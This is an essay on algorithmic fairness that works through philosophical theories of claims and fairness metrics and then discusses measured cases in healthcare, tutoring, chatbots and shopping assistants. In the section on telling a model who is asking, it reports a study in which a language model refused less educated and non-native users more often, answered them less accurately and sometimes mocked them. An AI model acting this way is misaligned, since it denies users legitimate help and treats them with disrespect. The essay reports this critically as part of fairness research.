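A gap between groups shows unequal treatment only if the people being compared have the same claim to the good being distributed. Suppose a hospital prescribes antibiotics to 40% of its patients in group A and 20% of those in group B. If bacterial infections are twice as common in group A, the hospital may be treating everyone correctly. If infections are equally common in both groups, it must be giving antibiotics to some people who don't need them or withholding them from some who do.

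According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, all comparative theories of fairness require treating like cases alike, but they differ on which similarities matter. Choosing a metric means taking a position on this. In medical diagnosis, for example, demographic parity compares all patients, equal opportunity compares only those who are ill, and calibration compares those who got the same diagnosis.

### Claims and their strength

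In the philosopher John Broome's theory, "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A claim is a reason to give someone a good that we owe to that person in particular, such as her need or a debt to her. Not every need creates a claim. In an example from Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, someone who needs an onion for his dinner has no claim to most people's onions, but he may have a claim to one from a neighbour he has helped.

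Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the principle with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two debts are equally strong reasons to pay, so Romeo should repay the same share of each, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. Claims can also differ in strength. If Anna worked on a joint project one day a week and Beta worked three, Beta's claim to the proceeds is three times as strong. If the proceeds are 20, Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

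Under Broome's principle, Romeo would be just as fair if he paid Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and kept the other 20, because each creditor would still get the same share of what he is owed. Romeo would even be fair if he paid them nothing. As Piller quotes him, Broome accepts that candidates for a good can be treated with perfect fairness even if they get "none at all".

Broome can say that levelling down makes things fairer, but he doesn't recommend it. He thinks people's claims ought to be satisfied as well, and he counts that as a requirement of goodness, not of fairness. Piller imagines a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, all with equally strong claims. The only perfectly fair option is to treat nobody, because treating some of them would be unfair to the rest, but the doctor should obviously treat somebody.

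Wintein and Heilmann think it is unfair for Romeo to keep the money. They call Abram's claim absolute because Romeo owes him 20 no matter what he owes anyone else. Anna's claim is "notional" because she is due only part of the 20, and how much depends on Beta's claim. In their theory, fairness requires satisfying absolute claims as far as possible, and this takes priority over proportionality when the two conflict.

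Absolute and notional claims roughly match Feinberg's non-comparative and comparative justice. For group B's patients, a right to 80% accuracy would be an absolute claim, while a right to a fair share of the developer's effort would be a notional one.

Some goods can't be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome recommends a lottery, which gives each of them a chance as a "surrogate" for the kidney. People with stronger claims should get better chances, but those with weaker claims should still get some chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to software that ranks candidates. If three people apply for a job with claims of strength 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, a weighted lottery gives them chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, whereas a ranking always picks the strongest candidate. If the same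 three people applied for similar jobs at three employers that all used this ranking, the third applicant would lose every time. With three separate lotteries, her chance of losing every time would be about 42%.

### Metrics as theories of who has a claim

An imperfect diagnostic assistant can't give everyone a correct diagnosis. But perhaps it can be fair in Broome's second-best way, by giving people with equal claims to a correct diagnosis an equal chance of getting one. Holm argues in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that several metrics that seem to conflict all apply this idea of fairness, but with different assumptions about what gives someone a claim.

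| What must be equal across groups | Whom it compares | What gives them equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients whom the assistant misses | Ill patients | Having the disease |
| Share of healthy patients whom it wrongly diagnoses | Healthy patients | Not having the disease |
| Share of positive diagnoses that are right | Patients with a positive diagnosis | Having received that diagnosis |

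This would explain the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly classified as dangerous 44.9% of the black offenders who did not reoffend, but only 23.5% of the white ones. The company that developed the program replied that offenders with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. On Holm's reading, ProPublica assumed that people who will not reoffend have equal claims, while the company assumed that people with the same score do.

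Loi, Herlitz and Heidari generalise the idea in *Fair equality of chances*. People who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same expected advantage, regardless of their group. The principle requires equalised odds if the justifying feature is someone's true condition and the advantage is the decision. If the decision is instead the justifying feature and the true condition is the advantage, it requires predictions to be equally reliable across groups.

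Holm thinks people's claims depend on their actual features rather than on predictions about them. A hiring example from Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, supports this. 500 men and 500 women apply for a position, and 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified, because past sexism kept women from getting experience. The hiring committee judges qualified and unqualified applicants correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27%). An approved woman is therefore much less likely to be qualified than an approved man, but Lippert-Rasmussen sees no unfair bias, since equally qualified people have the same chance of approval.

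He then supposes that the committee gives every man five extra points, which would narrow the difference in what its approval means. If fairness required closing that difference completely, men could still rightly complain of bias while the committee was favouring them, which is hard to believe.

The argument works well for jobs, but it is less clear in medicine. A patient deciding whether to have surgery knows her diagnosis but not her true condition. If positive diagnoses are right 89% of the time in group A and 67% in group B, a patient in group B could reasonably complain that she can't rely on hers as much. Perhaps ill patients have equal claims to treatment, and patients with the same diagnosis have equal claims to reliable information.

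### Group rates and individual chances

Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Holm's argument confuses groups with individuals. Broome's lottery gives each patient a chance of the kidney. Equal error rates require only that the assistant make mistakes equally often in each group, and we can't infer any particular patient's chance from that. Most software always gives the same answer for the same record. If such an assistant can't recognise a patient's faint rash, her chance of a correct diagnosis is zero, even if it diagnoses 75% of her group correctly.

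The problem remains when chances are not all zero or one. Suppose an assistant is 80% accurate for women in group A and men in group B, but 60% accurate for men in group A and women in group B. If the four sets of patients are equally large, accuracy is 70% for each ethnic group and each sex. Comparing ethnic groups or sexes separately therefore shows no difference, although a woman in group B is less likely to get an accurate answer than a woman in group A.

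Holm could reply that chances depend on what people know. To someone who knows only that a patient is in group B, the patient's chance of a correct diagnosis is 75%. But the hospital has her whole record, and it would be odd if her claim to fair treatment depended on nobody reading it. *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, also by Castro and Loi, instead treats group rates as the chances of hypothetical people who represent social roles. This makes sense of the probabilities, but an actual patient may wonder why a hypothetical person's prospects should satisfy her.

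In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro tries to rescue Holm's idea by asking what makes a lottery for a kidney fair if everything that happens is determined in advance. Each patient's chance of getting the kidney is then either zero or one. The lottery can still be fair if the result doesn't depend on something irrelevant to the patients' claims. For example, nobody who lost would have won by having friends at the hospital.

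For software, this leads back to counterfactual fairness. Castro imagines a law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grades and a test score. It admits a white man with an average of 3.5 and a test score of 150 because his predicted grade of 3.8 is above the cutoff of 3.7. If he had been a black woman who was just as capable and conscientious, discrimination would have lowered the average to 3.0 and the test score to 145. The school would have predicted a grade of 3.5 and rejected her. If only ability and conscientiousness give people a claim to a place, the school treats people with equal claims unequally.

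Castro also needs a way to give stronger claims better chances, and he suggests looking at how easily the outcome could have been different. Suppose a school could select applicants either by their two best results from three tests or by their parents' education, and both methods are equally accurate. A good applicant rejected because of bad luck in the tests could easily have been accepted, but one rejected because of her parents' education would be rejected in almost any similar situation.

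This distinction is useful in medicine. If the assistant misses a patient's disease because her photograph was blurred, a second photograph will probably correct the mistake. But if it can't recognise faint rashes, it will miss another patient's disease at every visit. An error rate counts both mistakes equally, even though the second patient had no real chance of a correct diagnosis from the assistant.

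The repair makes fairness harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient in slightly different circumstances. Group rates are easy to count, and Castro concludes that we should treat them as evidence about whether the wrong things influence a system's decisions. Like Broome, he does not say what gives people claims.

### Four choices behind a metric

In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) say that designing a fairness metric involves four choices. The designer must decide how good or bad each result is for the people it affects, which groups to compare, which members of those groups have equal claims, and what pattern the benefits should follow. To stop people from inventing convenient groups, the framework allows groups to be defined only by traits that plausibly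 help to cause inequality, such as race in a racist society.

Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the framework with a bank. A borrower who repays a loan gains 10 units, and one who defaults loses 5. An applicant the bank refuses loses 1 if she would have repaid and nothing if she would have defaulted. They suppose that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit, and that the bank should make the worse-off sex as well off as possible. Using German credit records, they tried different rules for approving men and women. The most profitable rule left creditworthy women worse off than creditworthy men. The fairest rule gave loans to everyone who would repay, but the bank would have lost money. Some rules in between were profitable and good for both sexes.

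To apply the framework to the diagnostic assistant, we need to know more than its overall accuracy. Suppose each group has 50 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, and the numbers of correct diagnoses are as follows.

| Patients | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Group A, healthy | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Group B, ill | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
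| Group B, healthy | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Each group's overall accuracy is the same as in the original example, but all of group B's gain has gone to its healthy patients. If the relevant claim is an ill person's claim to treatment, the gap between the groups is 30 percentage points (90% compared with 60%), and group B's ill patients have gained nothing. If everyone has an equal claim to a correct diagnosis, the gap is 15 points, as in the original example.

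It also matters how much damage each kind of mistake does. If missing a disease does five times as much damage as a false alarm, mistakes did 120 units of damage in each group before the assistant was introduced, and now do 30 in group A and 105 in group B.

The last choice is which pattern of results across groups to prefer. Suppose the hospital's original assistant finds 90% of group A's ill patients and 60% of group B's. The hospital could replace it with a levelled-down version that finds 60% in both groups, or with a compromise that finds 75% in group A and 70% in group B.

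| Pattern | What it aims for | Best assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | The smallest gap | Levelled-down (no gap) |
| Maximin | The best result for the worse-off group | Compromise (70%) |
| Prioritarian | The highest total, with the lower figure counting double here | Compromise (215, against 210 for the original and 180 for the levelled-down version) |
| Sufficientarian | Every group above a minimum, here 80% | None succeeds, but the original gets group A there |

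Hertweck and colleagues leave this choice to the people involved. Their framework can't determine which pattern is right for a hospital, but it prevents the hospital from adopting one without noticing.

Comparing groups is also only part of judging a distribution. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that group metrics detect whether departures from an ideal fall unevenly on different groups, but not how large those departures are. Suppose everyone should get enough of some medicine. If only 1% of each group gets enough, the groups are equal but the distribution is terrible. Group comparison helps when 95% of the population gets enough and the other 5% all belong to one group, because the overall result looks good even though the whole shortage falls on that group.

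### People whom a decision would affect in the same way

Some ill patients will recover only if they are treated, some will recover anyway, and some can't be helped. Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose comparing only people whom a decision would affect in the same way.

Let D be 1 if a patient gets the treatment and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be her outcome with treatment and Y(0) her outcome without it. Principal fairness requires

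P(D = 1 ∣ Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁, G = B)

for every pair of outcomes y₀ and y₁. Patients who would recover only with treatment, for example, must be equally likely to get it in both groups.

Comparing only the patients who need treatment to recover can reveal unfairness that a comparison of all ill patients misses. Suppose each group has 100 ill patients, of whom 60 need the treatment to recover and 40 would recover without it. An AI assistant recommends treatment for 60 patients in each group. In group A, all 60 of them need it, but in group B only 30 do. The treatment rate is 60% in both groups, but among those who need treatment it is 100% in group A and 50% in group B.

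Counterfactual fairness depends on what would happen if a patient's ethnicity were different, while principal fairness depends on what would happen if her treatment were different. The effect of treatment is usually easier to study, because doctors can assign treatment in a trial but can't assign ethnicity. Still, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even with trial data, a hospital needs assumptions to estimate how many of its patients would respond in each way.

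A more serious worry is that past injustice can affect who benefits from a decision. If doctors have long ignored group B's symptoms, more of its patients may arrive when surgery can no longer help. Principal fairness would compare them with patients in group A who are also beyond help, and it would be met if neither got surgery. Not operating may be the right decision for the surgeon, but the criterion doesn't account for why group B has so many such patients.

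### When one group is harder to diagnose

The same problem arises when a disease is harder to detect in one group. Suppose the assistant correctly diagnoses 95% of patients with bright rashes and 70% of patients with faint ones, whatever their ethnicity. If 80% of group A's patients have bright rashes but only 20% of group B's do, accuracy is 90% for group A and 75% for group B. The gap disappears when we compare patients whose rashes are equally bright.

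Whether that is the right comparison depends on what patients have a claim to, and Piller points out that Broome's theory doesn't determine what that is. For example, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce treatment than an old one if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if they have a claim only to medical attention. If patients have a claim to a correct diagnosis, those with faint rashes have as strong a claim as anyone else, and the gap is unfair even if nobody can close it. If they have a claim only to an equally careful attempt at diagnosis, a developer who did everything possible has satisfied it.

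The second view seems a better basis for blaming the developer, because nobody can owe patients a diagnosis that is impossible to make. But it doesn't justify comparing only equally bright rashes. A rash may look faint because the camera was designed for lighter skin, and software may do badly on faint rashes because its developer collected few pictures of them. If better data would raise accuracy on faint rashes from 70% to 90%, group B's accuracy would rise from 75% to 91%. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide the developer's neglect.

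### How people judge such gaps

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think a gap is fair when one group seems harder to diagnose. They asked 85 people 28 questions about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The questions included how accurate a model was when it learned from one race's data alone and how much data there was for each race, though some left out one or both of these facts.

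In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original accuracies.

Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Participants rated it significantly above the system that gave both races the average accuracy. They also tended to rate it above the one that raised both races to the higher accuracy, although the evidence for that was weaker.

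Someone who dislikes making Race A worse off has reason to prefer 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B to 83% for both. But it is strange to find the unequal result fairer than 88% for both, which helps Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a system could achieve 88% for both races, or assumed that it must have favoured Race B.

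When the race with lower accuracy had more data, so that a shortage of data couldn't easily explain the gap, participants rated keeping the gap significantly higher in most comparisons. When that race had less data, keeping the gap still got the highest average rating, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results fit the idea that people tolerate gaps caused by difficulty more than gaps caused by poor data, but the evidence is indirect because participants were never told what had caused the gap.

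The participants also differed from typical patients. Tong and colleagues recruited them through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the attention checks. Most had at least some knowledge of machine learning. Even if everyone shared their opinions, group B might still have a valid complaint.

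### When treating groups alike is a mistake

Belonging to a group can itself affect what someone should get. Castro usually assumes that race and sex are irrelevant to people's claims, but accepts that they could sometimes matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in language models, which many developers have trained not to distinguish between groups.

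Some of the cases Wang and colleagues use are factual. The US military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. Other cases involve values. Calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists because it repeats a stereotype, so a model that rates the two insults as equally harmful may be wrong. Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of question because a model can fail the first kind when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but people have to decide what the right answer is for the second.

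They wrote about 16,000 questions covering eight situations and put them to ten models. One of their measures is how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and another is how often the distinctions it makes are warranted. Both are necessary because, if half the questions call for a distinction, a model that always makes one gets 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second.

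Wang and colleagues found that being good at this is different from doing well on ordinary tests of bias, and that some methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it. One would expect this effect if those methods teach a model to ignore groups altogether.

A patient in group B might ask a language model what her disease looks like. If the model tells everyone to watch for a bright rash, it will pass a test of equal treatment. But she has the same claim to useful advice as a patient in group A, so the model has to tell her that her rash may be faint.

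## Measured cases of systems that help groups unequally

For the diagnostic assistant, we have both groups' accuracy with and without it. Researchers who study real systems seldom have all four figures. Most either measure a level gap or run a treatment test. Few also measure how people do without the system, which they need to show a gain gap.

### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

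The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be, and it did not use race. On average, care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors. Because the algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, a black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score. At the cutoff for the programme, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

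Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. To estimate what their share would have been if patients had been selected by illness, the researchers replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share to 46.5%. However, the calculation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which nobody could have known in advance. A more realistic baseline is an algorithm that predicts illness from the same records. When the researchers trained one, black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%, compared with 14.1% for a similar algorithm that predicted cost.

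Some common fairness metrics would not have detected the problem. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. By demographic parity, the algorithm favoured them. It was also roughly calibrated for cost, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The bias appears only when we compare equally ill patients, who have equal claims to extra care if illness is the basis for those claims.

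The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a version that predicted a mixture of illness and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They were still working towards a version for general use when the paper came out.

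Black patients who got a place on the programme presumably benefited, and those who missed out were no worse off than if it had never existed. But many of those who missed out were worse off than they would have been with an algorithm that predicted illness. The study establishes a level gap in access to care between equally ill patients, but it does not establish a gain gap because it did not measure how much the programme improved anyone's health.

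The case for calling this indirect discrimination is strong. As in *Griggs*, a neutral rule put black people at a disadvantage, and the developer could have used a better one. If indirect discrimination requires past direct discrimination, as some hold, critics would also have to show that discrimination, and not only poverty, explains why hospitals spent less on black patients. There is little sign of disrespect, because the developer's choice was normal in its industry, though that choice would have been harder to defend after 2019.

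### An AI tutor and disadvantaged pupils

Randomised trials can measure gains directly, because the control group shows how people would have done without the system. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in English secondary schools of Medly, a tutoring platform that uses language models to set and mark science questions. After a first test, software randomly assigned each of 929 pupils to spend 30 minutes a week either using Medly or revising with any other materials. Four weeks later, the pupils with Medly scored an average of 13.95 out of 35 and the others 11.39, after adjustment for their first test. The difference of 2.56 marks is about a third of a standard deviation.

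Disadvantaged pupils (those eligible for free school meals) gained 0.28 standard deviations from Medly, and other pupils gained 0.35. This small difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.25 marks in favour of one group to 3.39 marks in favour of the other. The average gain was only 2.56 marks, so the results are consistent with equal gains, but also with one group getting most of the benefit.

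The results also call for caution because almost a third of the pupils never took the second test, and more pupils dropped out of the control group than out of the Medly group. Some teachers had trouble with logins and mobile phones, which might matter more for pupils who have no computer at home, but survey responses about such problems came from only 6 of the 39 teacher-run trials. Some pupils in the control group used other revision websites, so the trial measured what Medly added to those, rather than what it would do for a pupil with nothing else.

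Older tutoring software has been studied for longer. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) pooled studies from American schools. The average gain was 0.27 standard deviations in studies of pupils learning English, 0.30 in studies of pupils in poverty, and 0.22 in studies that did not focus on a disadvantaged group. These averages give no sign that disadvantaged pupils gain less, but they come from different studies of different programs, so they can't show how two groups in the same classroom would gain from the same program. The analysis left out gender and ethnicity because more than half of the data on them was missing.

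If disadvantaged pupils gained less from an AI tutor than other pupils did, that would still not be enough to establish discrimination. One would also need to know why. If the tutor's explanations were suited to pupils who had a quiet room and an hour of free time, the developer could perhaps change them. If the disadvantaged pupils gained less only because their schools gave them less time with the tutor, the complaint would be against the schools.

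### Telling a model who is asking

Testing how a language model treats different users is easier than running a trial, because it needs no pupils or patients. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Before each question, they put a short description of the user, varying whether the user was highly educated, a native English speaker, or from the United States. A control condition omitted the description.

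On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control condition. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's small drop could have been chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% in the control condition. The other two models refused them no more often than in the control. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found that 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some of these imitated broken English. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users.

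Here the researchers found that the model treated identical questions differently depending on who asked. It could have done better, because it answered the same questions for other users. This differs from the case where an illness leaves fainter signs in group B and nobody could do better. A less educated user who describes himself to the model is worse off than if he had told it nothing. He may still be better off than without any AI, since most of the answers he gets may be right and the alternative might be a guess.

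Some difference in treatment would be reasonable, since a person with little schooling may want a simpler explanation. But this can't justify a wrong answer, and it is a poor reason for refusing to answer. The difference counts as discrimination on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition only if the users also belong to a socially salient group. People from Iran, for whom Claude did worse even when they were highly educated, seem to meet this condition easily, but it is less clear that people who left school early do.

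The experiment's main weakness is that real users rarely describe themselves like this. A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The three models are also old. Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two newer models in *Dialect vs Demographics* and found that users who said they were black got more refusals, but that writing the request in African American English did not make the answers worse.

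### Names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, looked for unequal treatment in more realistic conditions. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took 1.1 million real messages to ChatGPT and generated new replies as though the sender had a different name, choosing names that suggest a man or a woman and one of four races. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the replies.

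The study found no statistically significant difference in quality by sex or race, on measures that included accuracy, clarity and completeness. The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because replies vary at random, they subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype. The resulting rate for gender was below 1 in 1,000 for every model on a random sample of chats. It was higher when users asked for a story, reaching more than 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

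The result is less certain for race than for gender. When people rated some of the same pairs of replies for stereotypes, their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's for gender (0.86), less well for black and white names (0.67), and poorly for Hispanic and white names (0.34). OpenAI was also testing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the messages are private.

Even if we accept the result, it covers only treatment, and there could still be a level gap. Suppose women ask ChatGPT more often than men do about an illness on which its answers are poor. Women would then get worse answers on average, even though a man who sent the same message would get the same answer. To find that gap, researchers would have to grade the answers to the questions that men and women actually ask. The result is also compatible with that of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, because a first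 name gives a model much less information about someone than a paragraph about her schooling.

### A shopping assistant and the verb "to be"

Swapping names does not change dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, an assistant that answers questions about products on Amazon's American site. The auditors took example questions that Amazon had published and used software to rewrite them in five other dialects of English, some with typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

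Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Many of the extra errors came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When questions about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 out of 108 wrong (6%). When the only change was to drop the verb, it got 25 out of 36 wrong (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

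Rufus treats requests that mean the same thing unequally, and millions of people can use it. A shopper who gets no answer about a jacket can read the label on the product page, so apart from some lost time, she is probably about as well off as she would be without Rufus. Other shoppers gain a little convenience that she doesn't. The auditors did not measure either effect.

Critics calling this racial discrimination would need evidence about people. The audit used software-generated text, and its authors warn that it shows bias against writing in a dialect, not against black Americans or Singaporeans. Many people who drop the verb in conversation may include it when they type a question to a company. If customers do leave it out when typing, the complaint against Amazon would be fairly strong, because the mistake follows such a simple pattern that more training on such sentences would probably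 fix it. The complaint would be stronger still if Amazon knew about the pattern and did not fix it.

A system can pass a treatment test and still be useless, like an assistant that diagnoses everyone by tossing a coin. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models real hospital cases and changed only the patient's race and gender. The models had to decide whether the patient needed emergency care or should get opioid painkillers. The researchers warn that models often fall back on the most cautious answer for everyone, so the study combines its fairness score with a score for accuracy. Most models also became much less fair when they had less clinical information, perhaps because race and gender have more influence on an answer when there is little else to base it on.

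### Breast screening with and without AI

Medicine has some of the best evidence about gains from software, because hospitals keep records of how well doctors did on their own. Two large British studies ran software on past breast-screening X-rays (mammograms) and compared its results with those of the people who first read them.

In 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. The researchers observed no systematic differences between demographic groups.

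*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) used 306,839 cases. Two people normally read each mammogram in British screening, and the researchers replaced the second with AI. In every age, ethnicity and breast density group they examined, the results were at least about as good as with two human readers. This meets a no-harm condition with two human readers as the baseline, but it doesn't show whether the groups gained equally.

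The same study comes closer to measuring the gains in its data on cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, after human readers had given the woman a clear result. On its own, the AI flagged 41.2% of these cancers, and each one it flagged is a possible gain. The share ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across different groups of women, and was highest for those with dense breasts. Relative to the number of such cancers in each group, women with dense breasts could therefore gain about 40% more than the group with the lowest share. Breast density does not define a social group, and few people would call this difference discrimination. The same calculation by ethnicity would be a good test of whether the AI helps some ethnic groups less than others.

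### A fair system that widened a gap

The closest real case to the diagnostic assistant is the experiment in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024). Doctors from 39 countries looked at photographs of skin disease and gave a diagnosis, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their minds. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors. Without AI, the doctors were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was right 47% of the time and worked about equally well on all skin tones.

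| Doctors | Correct first diagnosis without AI | With AI | Gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | No significant change |
| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% | Widened by 5 points |

(The accuracy figures are for the eight main diseases in the experiment.)

Primary-care doctors became 9 percentage points more accurate on average. If about a third of the photographs showed dark skin, a 5-point difference in improvement between skin tones would mean that accuracy rose for both groups, by roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin.

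An audit of the AI alone would have missed the gap, because the gap came from how doctors used the AI's suggestions. Groh and colleagues think primary-care doctors may know too little about dark skin to tell which suggestions to rule out. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Even without AI, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin.

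The patient's skin tone therefore seems to explain the smaller gain, at least in part. Calling this discrimination in the moralised sense also requires showing that somebody wrongly failed to prevent it. The developer has a good defence, since its software was equally accurate for everyone. A hospital that used the software without training its doctors has a weaker defence, particularly if it could have sent the difficult cases to a dermatologist. Small design choices can matter too. Primary-care doctors' accuracy with AI was 7 points lower when the button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the main diagnosis came last instead of first.

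The experiment was only a simulation in which each doctor saw a single photograph and could not examine or question the patient. The researchers also chose the eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected to find differences between skin tones in those diseases, so the gaps may be smaller for others.

### The evidence that is missing

Most studies of AI and skin disease measure only differences in performance between groups. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined 18 of these studies and found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. A review from the same year, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model was significantly worse at recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on darker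 skin.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found that differences in disease mattered more than skin tone in its tests of these systems. The collections of pictures that developers train them on contain little dark skin, but the paper points out that they also consist mainly of cancers. Clinics whose patients have darker skin often see more eczema, ringworm and scabies. A system that fails to recognise eczema on dark skin may never have learned to recognise eczema at all. If this is right, collecting more pictures of cancer on dark skin would not help patients with darker skin much. They could still have a complaint of indirect discrimination if developers concentrated on the diseases of the patients they already served best.

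Few studies include the comparison needed to show which groups gain less from AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) reviewed 15 studies from primary care and found only 4 that compared doctors with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) found only one test of dermatologists working with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 studies of how well doctors and medical students diagnose different skin tones, but excluded studies that tested only software.

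There is some evidence about how doctors perform without AI, and more about how AI performs without doctors. We can't calculate the gain from AI assistance by subtracting one from the other, because the studies used different patients and diseases. Groh and colleagues' results also show that doctors don't simply adopt the software's suggestions, so the AI's performance alone can't stand in for that of doctors using it.

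Cost is probably part of the explanation for the lack of studies, because a gain gap takes many more patients to detect than a level gap. Suppose a hospital tests the diagnostic assistant on 100 patients from each group. It should find a level gap of about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it can be fairly confident that there is a gap. To measure the gain gap, it also needs 100 patients from each group whom doctors diagnose without the assistant. With *n* patients in each of the four sets, the margin of error is approximately

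1.96 × √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ n]

With 100 patients in each set, the margin of error is 17 points. The two groups' gains differ by 15 points, so the hospital couldn't rule out that both gained equally. With 1,000 patients in each set, or 4,000 in all, the margin falls to about 5 points. A study usually needs fewer patients if the same doctors diagnose the same patients before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, as they did in Groh and colleagues' study.

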